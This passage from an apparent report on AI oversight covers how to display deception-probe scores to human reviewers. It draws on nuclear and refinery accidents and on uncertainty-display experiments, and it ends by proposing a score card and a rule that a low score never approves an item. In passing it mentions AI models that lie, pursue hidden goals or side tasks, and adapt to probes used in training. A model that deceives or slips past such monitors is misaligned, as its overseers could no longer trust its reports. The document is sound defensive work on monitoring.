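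The awake volunteers were even more valuable because they could signal that they were conscious while the index suggested they weren't. Specially trained models are the closest substitute, but as with the maths model, people can dispute whether they are lying.

Patients also don't adapt to the monitor, so a BIS error rate measured this year should hold next year if the drugs and patients stay the same. A language model can adapt to a probe if its developers use the score in training, as in the preference-learning study, or repeatedly choose versions that score well. A probe's record on past models is therefore weaker evidence than a medical monitor's record on past patients.

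One advantage of probes over hospital monitors is that a researcher can run the same conversation again with a different system prompt and compare the scores, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation with a single detail changed. The 2015 experiment needed ten people willing to be paralysed while awake, but an equivalent experiment on a model needs only computing time and someone who can tell which of its answers were lies.

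## Evidence from industrial control rooms

Operators of nuclear plants and refineries can't look inside a reactor or a sealed tower, so they infer what is happening there from instruments. Investigators have reconstructed several accidents in which operators relied on a misleading instrument. The best documented is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

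In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, pumps elsewhere in the plant stopped, the water heated up and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, estimates that about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. Most of the fuel rods ruptured.

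A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open was off. The operators took this to mean the valve had shut. But the light depended only on the signal sent to the valve, and no instrument on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

The signal and the valve's position always agree when the valve works, so normal operation would never have revealed the difference between them. If the valve sticks open, the light looks the same as when the valve has closed. In the terms used earlier for clear readings, the light had a recall of zero for this fault, and its reading should not have changed anyone's estimate of the odds that the valve was stuck.

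A deception score is also a proxy, and an overseer can mistake it for a direct reading of whether the model is deceiving someone. Tests on familiar lies can't reveal cases where the model misleads someone without producing the pattern the probe detects, just as watching the valve close normally couldn't reveal what the light would show when the valve stuck.

### Why the light prevailed

The operators had plenty of other evidence of a leak.

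| When | What they could see | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Pressure fell while the water level in a connected tank rose | Concluded that the system had too much water |
| First two hours | The drain pipe beyond the valve reached 285°F | Blamed an old leak and leftover heat |
| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | Did not trace the water to the valve |
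| By about 4:39 | The building grew hotter, its pressure rose, and the sump held over six feet of water | Started fans and stopped the sump pumps |
| After 5:00 | The main cooling pumps shook violently because steam had mixed with the water | Shut down all four pumps by 5:41 |

The pipe temperature should have been the clearest sign of an open valve. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as evidence of an open valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor testified that the pipe normally read about 198°F, so the crew had grown used to high readings. They also knew that the valve had opened briefly, which would have heated the pipe anyway.

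The rising water level reading did more direct damage. It came from the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and the operators used it to judge how much water the whole system contained. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor boiled and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the core was losing coolant. The operators responded by cutting the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

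The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling water running. The indicator light was therefore only part of the cause. Because of it the operators missed the leak, and the water level reading then led them to think the reactor needed less water. Each reading made the other more believable, although neither directly measured what the operators took it to show. Two probes could mislead an overseer in the same way if they agree because they rely on the same features of the activations.

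The Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on earlier warnings, and didn't accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. There too, the tank level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency water supply. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. His company sent no new instructions to the plants in the 13 months before the accident.

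### The same fault with a better indicator

A reactor at Beznau, Switzerland, had the same fault in 1974, with far less harm. After Three Mile Island, Ross (1979) sent American plants accounts of it in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*. A bracket on one of the relief valves broke and the valve stayed open. The operator recognised the failure and closed a backup valve two or three minutes after the reactor shut down. The core stayed covered and the fuel was undamaged.

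An indicator in the Beznau control room was connected to a switch on the valve stem, so it showed the valve's actual position rather than just the signal sent to it. The operator could also see pressure and temperature rising in the tank that collected the escaping steam. A staff memo from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that these indications seemed to have given the operator enough information to diagnose the problem reasonably quickly.

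The two accidents aren't a controlled comparison. Beznau had a different design, and its steam generators kept receiving water, while Three Mile Island's lost their supply. The memo also doesn't separate the effect of the switch from that of the tank readings. Still, the switch removed the ambiguity that had misled the operators at Three Mile Island, without requiring anyone to interpret more data.

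For some AI decisions, an overseer can have a measurement like the one from that switch. If an agent reports that it has fixed a program, the display can show the test results instead of a score for whether the agent believes its report. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether a model has a hidden goal.

The Swiss incident also began with a testing error. After maintenance on the valves meant to relieve steam pressure, technicians tested the control circuit in two halves. Each half passed, but nobody noticed a wrong connection between them, and the valves failed to open. The same error would be easy to make with a probe and its display, which could each pass their own tests while the software between them attaches the score to the wrong answer.

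### Safety displays after the accident

American regulators responded with two programmes, which *Experience in the review of utility control room design review* traces to the official inquiries into Three Mile Island. One required plant owners to review their control rooms using human factors engineering, the study of how to fit equipment to the people who operate it. The other, which the NRC approved in November 1980, required every plant to install a safety parameter display. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* says the display is meant to help staff determine the plant's safety status in an emergency and decide whether they need to act to protect the core.

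These displays gather several important variables in one place, and some calculate how the variables relate. A good example is the subcooling margin, which shows how close the water is to boiling:

margin = boiling temperature at the current pressure − measured temperature

Before the incident at Beznau, the pressure was 154 bar, at which water boils at about 344°C. The coolant averaged 298.5°C, so the margin to boiling was about 46°C. With the valve stuck open, the pressure fell to about 70 bar, which lowered the boiling point to roughly 285°C. The coolant was also at about 285°C by then, so no margin was left and steam formed. Operators can't see the margin from the temperature or the pressure alone. At Three Mile Island, where the water reached its boiling point five and a half minutes into the accident, a display of the margin could have warned the operators that a high tank level didn't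 mean the reactor was full.

When plants had to install such displays, there was little evidence that they improved decisions. *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170, Emergency Response Facility Design and V&V Process* (Dick, 1983) describes a simulator study by Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer that was developing its own display. *Evaluation of safety parameter display concepts* appears to describe the same study, and reports that the participants were licensed operators who faced seven simulated accidents.

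The operators rarely had trouble detecting the first failure, but they had problems later, when they misunderstood the plant's condition or an action didn't work as intended. They generally didn't correct these errors before the exercise ended unless the instructor stepped in, and some corrections took up to eight minutes. The displays could help by giving operators better feedback. In one exercise, an operator misread a scale and reported that a damaged steam generator was empty, but a colleague saw from the safety display that it still contained water.

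Design made a large difference. The Westinghouse prototype gave operators what they needed in 36 of 40 consultations, while most consultations of a rival prototype were unsuccessful. Across both, almost 30% of consultations were unsuccessful. The rival updated its data only every 30 seconds, and its logarithmic graphs made it hard to see peaks and rates of change. Westinghouse ran the analysis that favoured its own prototype, and it counted useful consultations, not better outcomes. It didn't statistically compare crews with and without a display, because the retraining schedule limited the experiment and crews varied too much in how they responded. According to Dick's enclosure, nobody had yet made such a quantitative evaluation of any control-room change in a full-scale simulator.

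Many of the displays then worked poorly in real plants. In 1985, NRC staff surveyed six plants, five of which had declared their displays operational. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports that two of those five displays were not operational. Half of the plants surveyed had invalid data or alarms that could mislead users, in most cases because nobody had kept the software up to date with the plant. For instance, engineers had changed alarm limits without entering the new ones, and didn't routinely check the calibration. At one plant, people outside the control room regularly changed or interrupted the display without telling the operators.

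Some operators refused to use these displays under any circumstances, and the NRC considered operators justified in avoiding the unreliable ones. Operators distrusted the displays more where they had played no active part in the design. The survey also found three plants where nobody had defined what the display was for in an emergency or who should watch it.

*Safety parameter display systems* reports that by 1988, after about 50 audits, roughly 70% of the displays that plant owners had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement. The audits found no serious safety concerns, and a display that failed a requirement could still be useful. But years after the order, most plants still couldn't reliably show several variables together, even though the idea was sound. An internal score can go out of date in more ways than a plant display, because a new version of the model can change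 the activations themselves.

### When too many alarms sound at once

More indicators don't help if operators can't tell which ones matter. At Three Mile Island, over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and a yellow maintenance tag covered a light showing that another valve was wrongly closed. The company that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

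Industry later set numerical limits on alarms, mainly in EEMUA 191, a British guide for plant operators, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. These documents treat about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as an acceptable average for one operator, and about twice that as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and floods should take up less than about 1% of the time. Only about 5% of alarms should have high priority, so that the label still distinguishes the most urgent ones.

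These limits help show how much work false alarms can create. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, the probe raised 20,092 flags. At 150 a day, one person would need about 134 days to deal with them. The real figure could be much higher, because the limits assume an operator who knows the plant and often has a prepared response, whereas a reviewer might need an hour to read one agent's log. Because the limits come from experience with industrial operators, a company would have to measure how many flags its own reviewers can examine well.

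### Texas City and the missing balance

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had been restarting a distillation tower. For more than three hours, flammable liquid flowed in and none flowed out, until the tower overflowed and the escaping vapour ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower's level reading had been falling towards 8 feet while the liquid was rising to about 158 feet.

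The level instrument covered only the bottom of the tower. It sensed the buoyancy of a weight in the liquid, which increases with depth only until the weight is fully covered. Heating the liquid made it less dense, which reduced the buoyancy, so the display showed a slowly falling level. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

This reading was harder to recognize as wrong than the valve light because it changed over time. A frozen number might have made someone suspicious, but a gentle decline suggested that the instrument was working and the tower was under control. A probe used outside the range of its training data could also produce scores that vary plausibly from one answer to the next.

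The operators could have caught the error by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. Their control system displayed the two figures on different screens and didn't calculate how much liquid the tower should contain.

The investigation found that senior managers had made a similar error by treating a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. That rate mostly reflects frequent accidents such as falls and cuts. It contains little information about the risk of rare disasters, which depends on factors such as the condition of alarms and the quality of start-up procedures. A company that judged a model by its average deception score would run the same risk, since thousands of honest everyday answers could keep the average low even if the model told one dangerous kind of lie.

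### Displays that make a bad sensor stand out

Ecological interface design is meant to prevent such errors by drawing the physical relations between variables on the screen. Jens Rasmussen, whose model of operators' decisions Westinghouse had used in its simulator study, developed the approach with Kim Vicente. A conventional "mimic" display resembles a plumbing diagram with a number beside each pump and tank. An ecological display also shows the constraints that the numbers must satisfy, such as the conservation of mass and energy, so the operator can see when the numbers are inconsistent.

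For a tank with straight sides, the constraint is

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

Suppose 100 litres a minute flow into a tank and 60 flow out. After ten minutes, the tank should contain 400 litres more. If its floor measures 2 square metres, the level should have risen by 20 centimetres. An ecological display might join the two flows with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be changing. If the slope indicates a rising level but the measured level is falling, either a sensor is wrong or the tank has a leak.

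One equation can reveal a conflict, but the operator needs a further measurement, such as the weight of the tank, to identify the cause. Ecological displays therefore depend on having enough sensors, and a faulty sensor can distort every shape on the screen that uses its reading.

A Canadian and Norwegian team compared ecological displays with conventional mimic displays in a full-scale simulator of a boiling-water reactor. Six crews of licensed operators from an identical plant worked through realistic faults using the two kinds of display. When operators had no written procedure for a fault, the ecological displays improved their awareness of what was happening in the plant, mainly while they were still detecting the fault. In other conditions the ecological displays gave no advantage, and crews using the conventional displays sometimes did better.

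With only six crews, the experiment couldn't measure small effects, but the pattern makes sense. Operators following a procedure already know which readings to check, so seeing how the variables relate helps them less. Showing these relationships seems most useful for faults nobody has anticipated, which is also where overseers most need help with a deceptive model.

### Why the physics doesn't carry over

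Probe designers can't copy the central feature of these displays, because no known equation connects a deception score to anything else an overseer can measure. An operator who knows that a tower has taken in liquid for three hours and released none can tell that a level reading of 8 feet is wrong. An overseer can't check a deception score of 0.12 against a transcript in this way, because any transcript is compatible with that score.

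Adding more probes doesn't supply the missing equation. Designers could learn how several scores usually vary together and warn the overseer when the pattern breaks. But unlike conservation of mass, which holds even in an accident that nobody has seen before, a learned pattern may fail in those conditions, along with the probes it was meant to check.

Logic provides a few weaker constraints. FIBS asks a model whether it answered truthfully, and the replies "Yes" and "No" can't both be true. If the probe gives both replies a high score, an overseer has reason to distrust the reading. Passing this check proves little, because a probe can score one reply high and the other low and still be wrong about which is the lie.

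Records of what an agent did are more useful because an overseer can compare them with the agent's report, much as a refinery operator could compare the two flows. But the Bird Labs model's denials to free-tier customers leave no such record.

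## Choosing how to show the score and its uncertainty

An overseer usually can't check a deception score, so the display has to show how reliable the score is, which "Deception 0.12" in green does not do. Researchers have compared other formats in experiments on forecasts, medical advice and image labels, but hardly ever with scores read from activations, so a designer has to rely on findings from those fields.

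### A trend over time

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving flight simulator. A neural-network decision aid helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw the aid's confidence in its own performance, updated throughout the flight.

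Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An overall reliability figure doesn't help a pilot decide which advice to doubt, and an AUROC printed beside a deception score has the same weakness. But the second group in the experiment both got figures for their current situation and saw those figures change, so the result doesn't show that a history works better than the current value alone.

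For an agent, a trend chart could show the score at every step. If the score rose from 0.05 to 0.30 at step 40, a gauge with a threshold of 0.5 would stay green, but the chart would show the overseer where to start reading. The updating personality chart described earlier also brought people's ratings closer to the internal scores than a fixed chart did.

A long run of steady, low scores is less reassuring than it looks, because the same error may affect every reading. The pilots could also feel whether the aircraft was responding, which probably helped them change course, but an overseer gets no such feedback from a model that lies well.

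### Percentages and colours

A bare percentage is compact and, if the score is calibrated, accurate. But as noted earlier, even an accurate confidence score may not improve people's decisions. One reason, from previous research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), is that people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

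The choice of percentage matters too. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues showed 408 people bus predictions in a mock-up phone app and asked them up to 40 times when they would go to the stop. People earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile, lost coins for time spent waiting, and learned after each choice whether they had caught the bus. The researchers compared the average payoff of each choice with the best payoff possible.

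Some participants saw a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would come then or later. When the stated chance was 60% or 99%, people improved with practice. When it was 85%, they learned very little and ended up doing about as well as people who saw only a single predicted time. All three versions described the same kind of forecast, but each gave the chance for only one time, which may not have been what the passenger needed to know.

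Colour bands lose more information than a percentage. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get different colours even though they are nearly the same. A green light beside an answer awaiting approval also comes close to telling the overseer to approve it. In another icing experiment, Sarter compared status displays, which report a condition, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

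People also associate traffic-light colours with danger. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) used red, yellow and green symbols to show how confident forecasters were in a wind forecast. The colours affected decisions about as much as words giving the same information, but people rated them a much more intuitive sign of danger than words, blur or transparency. If red already stands for a high deception score, a designer shouldn't also use it for low confidence in the probe. Neither of these experiments compared a coloured score with the same score in black, so we can only guess at the effect of colour alone.

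### Intervals, frequencies and dots

An interval shows a range of plausible values, such as 0.05 to 0.30 around a reading of 0.12. It is probably the most familiar way to show uncertainty, but it did poorly in the bus experiment. One group saw bars covering the middle 50% and 95% of likely arrival times. Even in the last few choices, the researchers' statistical model predicted that some of this group's decisions would earn less than 70% of the best possible payoff.

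People may read an interval as a yes-or-no signal. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people acted more cautiously when a wind forecast showed a 95% interval than when it showed a 50% interval. The 95% interval is wider and so more likely to cross the danger line, and readers seem to react to whether it does. An overseer who sees an interval from 0.05 to 0.30 and an alarm line at 0.5 could conclude that the answer is safe even allowing for error.

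A natural frequency replaces the percentage with a count, such as "of 10,000 answers with this reading, about 5 contain a lie". This shows what the number is a share of, and 5 in 10,000 is probably easier to picture than 0.05%. The evidence for using it here is indirect, because Fernandes and colleagues drew on earlier research in which frequencies improved statistical reasoning but didn't test a frequency written as a sentence. Counts with different denominators, such as "1 in 200" and "7 in 1,500", are hard to compare, so every card should use the same one. A count can also mislead because it sounds like something somebody observed, even when it rests on a guess about how common lies are.

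Quantile dot plots show the frequency as a picture. The designer divides a forecast into, say, 50 equally likely outcomes and draws each as a dot above the time when the bus would arrive, so each dot represents a 2% chance. If a passenger plans to reach the stop in eight minutes and there are three dots to the left of eight, the chance of having missed the bus is 6%.

Plots with 50 dots were the best format in the bus experiment. By the last trial, people who used them made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than people who saw a single arrival time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 4 points lower than in the single-time group. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each possible arrival time did nearly as well. Plots with 20 dots matched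 the best sentence on average, but their results varied less, so they probably helped the weakest users more.

Two things limit how far this applies to overseers. Passengers improved because they learned the outcome of every choice, which overseers seldom do. Also, a dot that represents 2% can't show a risk of one in 10,000. Adding dots doesn't solve this, because in earlier tests on small screens, people read probabilities no better from denser plots than from an ordinary curve. Dots are more useful for showing where a reading falls among known cases, because those shares are large enough to count in dots.

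### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every answer that the system can't rule out. The usual method, conformal prediction, starts with cases whose right answers are known. For each case, it computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, then finds the cutoff *q* that about 95% of these values fall below, with a small correction for sample size. For a new case, the set contains every answer *y* for which

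1 − probability of *y* < *q*

If new cases resemble the known ones, the set will contain the right answer about 95% of the time. A large set means the prediction is uncertain.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these sets on 450 people who labelled objects in photographs, emotions in comments or names in sentences. Each person had no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a prediction set, which varied in length. The researchers matched the lists and sets to contain the right answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the sets than with the lists, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. When labelling emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists.

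People did best when the set contained only one answer. A less efficient version of the method, which produced larger sets with the same guarantee, lowered accuracy on the emotion task to 56.9%. There was no consistent effect on speed. On two of the three tasks, however, the model's top answer was right more often than the people using the sets.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result, from a study with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. On ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with prediction sets than with a display of the model's top predictions. The sets helped on photographs that the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, frost and snow. On the hardest of these, the top ten predictions included the right label only 20% of the time, compared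 with 90% for the sets. But those sets averaged 91 labels, and the method's guarantee doesn't cover images so unlike the ones used to set the cutoff.

A deception probe has only two possible labels, so long lists aren't a problem. Suppose a calibrated score of 0.12 gives "lie" a probability of 0.12 and "honest" 0.88. With *q* at 0.5, the set contains only "honest". With *q* at 0.9, it contains both labels, and the display would show "can't tell", which is better than a green light.

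The guarantee is weak because it applies to all cases taken together. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a display that always shows "honest" is right 99.99% of the time, so it meets a 95% target while missing every lie. A designer would need a separate guarantee that the set includes "lie" for 95% of lies. This amounts to requiring 95% recall and depends on having realistic lies to test, which brings back the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues described.

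The best way to act on a set is also underdefined, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). The paper cites work showing that sets suit people who want to limit the worst outcome, a goal that may not fit every task. An overseer who investigates whenever "lie" is in the set is following that cautious strategy and would have to accept the resulting workload.

### Alarms that state a likelihood

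A graded alarm has several levels and gives the likelihood for each. The figures Hollinsworth and colleagues reported for one probe at three thresholds are enough to build an example. The last column assumes that one step in 1,000 belongs to a hidden side task.

| Alarm level | Share of side-task steps | Share of harmless steps | Chance that the step belongs to a side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73.0% | 1% | 1 in 15 |
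| Medium | 10.3% | 1% | 1 in 98 |
| Low | 10.3% | 3% | 1 in 292 |
| None | 6.4% | 95% | 1 in 14,800 |

A single alarm at the loosest of these thresholds would be right about once in 54 times on average, but a high alarm is about 20 times as likely to be right as a low one. An overseer with limited time should therefore spend it on the high alarms. These likelihoods hold only for this model and this base rate, though, and people could easily keep using a label such as "high" after both have changed.

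In the closest experiment, Poelitz and colleagues tested spoken-style warnings rather than alarms. They used a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see the board. They showed 210 people recordings of such moves, about 36% of which were correct, and asked what they would do next. Some of the AI's messages included a hedge, a phrase that expressed doubt about the move.

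| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a description of the piece it placed | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Well-aimed hedges helped a lot, but the researchers had placed them using the correct answers, which no real system would have. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty were barely better than random at flagging errors. With the description alone, people accepted right moves about 21 points more often than wrong ones, and adding these hedges cut that gap to 10 points.

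Graded alarms are therefore worth having only if the probe ranks cases well. The FIBS probes ranked agent steps much better than this model ranked its own moves, but they did far worse on some hidden goals. The improvement in the table with the smallest drawback was the plain description of what the AI had done. It cut the acceptance of wrong moves by about a quarter and barely reduced the acceptance of right ones.

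### Several scores and missing readings

Separate scores for deception, harmfulness and confidence let an overseer see which problem the system has detected, whereas a combined score hides it. But people may assume the separate scores cover everything that could be wrong, especially if one of them is missing.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied that situation with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read about hospital patients who were short of breath and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which a patient could have in any combination. An AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, shown on a coloured bar. For one group of clinicians, the researchers withheld the scores that were wrong and showed a message saying that the model "defers to you".

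| | Correct decisions | Treated a condition that was absent | Failed to treat a condition that was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding incorrect scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment. Many clinicians apparently took a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, although all the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a score could be missing whether the AI had rated the condition likely or unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with scores may also have come to mind more easily.

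The experiment favored the method because the researchers knew the diagnoses and could withhold every wrong score, while a real system has to estimate which of its readings are invalid. With AI, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the others. Experience may explain the smaller increase, but the experienced group also differed in age and training.

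An overseer who makes the same mistake would read a missing deception score as "no deception". The display must still hide the score when an input lies outside the tested range, because showing a wrong number reduced overall accuracy even more. A grey panel could replace the score with the message "No valid reading: this conversation is longer than any we tested". The space shouldn't be blank or green. The system should also count these cases separately from clear readings.

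### Doubt about the probe itself

Most of these formats show uncertainty about the case, for example by reporting how many tested answers with this score were lies. They don't show the doubt about whether those tests apply to the answer on the screen. An interval can even hide that doubt, because testing more cases of the same unsuitable kind narrows the interval.

Fygenson and colleagues tested what happens when a display shows both an interval and a statement of confidence. In their first experiment, 296 people played the operator of an electrical grid and decided whether to cut the power before high winds could start a fire. A chart showed the forecast with a 50% interval. Some charts also had a sentence below them giving the forecasters' confidence in the prediction as high or low. The payments made cutting the power worthwhile once the chance of dangerous wind passed 35%.

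A "high confidence" label had little effect. A "low confidence" label led more people to cut the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but fewer when it was 50% or 75%. Both shifts cost money on average, because the outcomes in the experiment followed the charts regardless of the label. In real life, a forecast that experts distrust may well be worse, and the researchers leave open how much the label should change a decision. A second experiment, with 314 people and symbols as well as words, largely repeated the pattern. A "medium" label had no consistent effect.

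When a deception score is low, adding "Low confidence in this probe" might make an overseer more careful, as intended. When the score is high, the same words might make them less willing to act, so that a real alarm goes unanswered. Warnings in the experiments by Li and colleagues had a similar side effect, leading people to reject good advice as well as bad.

A more specific statement, such as "Not tested on conversations with several turns", may avoid some of this. It gives a reason to distrust an all-clear reading without suggesting that a high reading is a fluke.

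### Judging before seeing the score

Asking people for their own view before showing them the score should stop them from anchoring on it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, used this order in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. On the collaborative questions, each team agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving its final answer.

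Teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone, and they rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7% of opportunities). They more often kept a wrong answer when an AI had the right one (3.9%), and that figure rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's mistake. Committing to an answer can therefore make people harder to correct, particularly when something on the screen seems to confirm it. An overseer who writes "looks honest" and then sees a low deception score could become harder to correct in the same way.

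When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence percentage to choose between their answers was about as accurate as choosing at random. Explanations that pointed to particular clues in the question made players 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. But players also trusted explanations for superficial features, such as quotations, that didn't predict whether the AI was right.

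All the teams answered before seeing the AI, so the tournament can't show how much that order helped. Nor did it measure the drawbacks of that order. An overseer who handles 150 items a day and spends two extra minutes on each would need five more hours. Overseers may also resent having to answer first. In interviews reported in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, professional pilots said they wouldn't blindly trust a tool that helps choose an alternative airport, but they rejected deliberate exercises in calibrating their trust at the moment of decision.

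A reasonable compromise is to require a first judgement only for major approvals and for a random sample of routine ones. Overseers could also practise on answers known to be true or false before they start work, so that the practice doesn't delay any decisions.

### Would a busy reviewer use anything more than a light?

A practical objection is that overloaded reviewers may ignore a card full of caveats but will at least use a simple light. There is evidence for the first part. Zhang and colleagues' sets of dozens of labels were a burden on easy images, and the clinicians found cases slightly harder when the AI withheld some of its scores. More than 100 alarms did not help the operators at Three Mile Island.

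The successful formats let people read off what the decision required, such as the chance of missing the bus. The amount of information doesn't explain which formats worked. In the bus experiment, the 50-dot plot contained far more information than a single time or a sentence, and it fitted into one row of a phone screen. People finished the whole task, including 40 decisions and a survey, in about ten minutes on average. A plot that combined a curve with an interval, so that users could choose their level of detail, led to less consistent decisions than the dots.

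People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to choosing a display. At the end of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants said how much they would pay to use their display again. They offered roughly the same amount for each kind and, if anything, undervalued the prediction sets.

A light that misses 60% of lies may be worse when people use it than when they ignore it, if it replaces a check they would otherwise have made. The second half of the objection overlooks this by assuming that using a signal is always good. The objection does justify keeping the card short and leaving the details one click away.

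### Redesigning "deception 0.12, green"

Suppose a company has tested its probe on 500 honest answers and 500 lies that a prompt instructed the model to tell, all from single-turn conversations. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe has 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. These figures are invented, but the rates are like the FIBS probe's median result on hidden goals. The card could show the results as two rows of 50 dots, with each dot standing for ten answers.

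| Score | Honest answers (dots out of 50) | Lies (dots out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 28 | 9 |
| **0.1 to 0.2 (this reading)** | **14** | **7** |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.5 or above | 1 | 20 |

A score of 0.12 falls in a range that contains 14 of the honest dots and 7 of the lies. Such a score is half as common among lies as among honest answers, so it roughly halves the risk that the answer is a lie. If 10 to 100 of every 100,000 answers are lies, then about 5 to 50 of every 100,000 answers with this score would be lies. By the same calculation, even a red reading of 0.5 or above would mean only about 200 to 2,000 lies per 100,000 answers.

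| Part of the card | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Reading | 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Highest average over any ten tokens. Not the chance of a lie. |
| Known cases | Two rows of dots, with this reading marked. "14 of 50 honest answers and 7 of 50 lies scored in this range." |
| Remaining risk | "Of 100,000 answers with a reading like this, about 5 to 50 contain a lie. Without the reading: 10 to 100." |
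| Where to look | Links to the three passages with the highest scores, shown in the full transcript |
| Not tested | Lies the model tells without instructions; conversations with several turns; other system prompts; misleading omissions |

The card has no green and doesn't recommend approval, in line with Sarter's finding on command displays. The dots show at a glance that many lies score as low as this answer. The card also shows the risk before and after the reading side by side, as frequencies, so the overseer can see how little the probe's reading changed it.

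Links to passages have the best experimental support of any part of the display, because describing the AI's move and citing particular clues both helped people catch mistakes. But the links can also mislead, because people tend to trust quotations, and the passage where the probe reacted most strongly may not be where the lie is. Each link should therefore open the whole transcript at that passage instead of showing an isolated extract.

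The range of 5 to 50 comes entirely from not knowing how common lies are. Chance variation in the test cases could move either end by up to about 30%, which is small compared with that tenfold range. Neither the range nor the 30% accounts for the possibility that the probe responds differently to spontaneous lies than to instructed ones, so the last line of the card has to stay visible, not behind a link.

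If the next answer comes at the end of a ten-turn conversation, the company has no test results that apply to it. The card should then replace the dots and the frequency with the grey text "No valid reading. This does not mean the answer is honest."

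## Setting the sign-off rule, testing the display and keeping it valid

An overseer with a long queue may still approve an answer because its score is low, even when the card is carefully designed. A company can guard against this with a one-way rule, under which a high score may stop an item or send it for more checks, but a low score is never enough to approve it. Approval has to rest on other evidence, such as a person's reading of the transcript, test results or limits on what an agent can do.

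Before anyone sees a score, the company decides which checks each kind of item needs. The score can then add checks but can't remove any, like a brain monitor used only as an alarm.

The rule allows some outputs to go out unread. For example, a company may choose not to review ordinary chat because mistakes there do little harm, and use a probe to interrupt the few exchanges that look dangerous. The company then bases its approval on its judgement about that kind of traffic, which would still hold if the probe broke. A simple way to check whether a team follows the rule is to ask why it would have approved the same item with the probe switched off.

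### What the rule costs, and when to relax it

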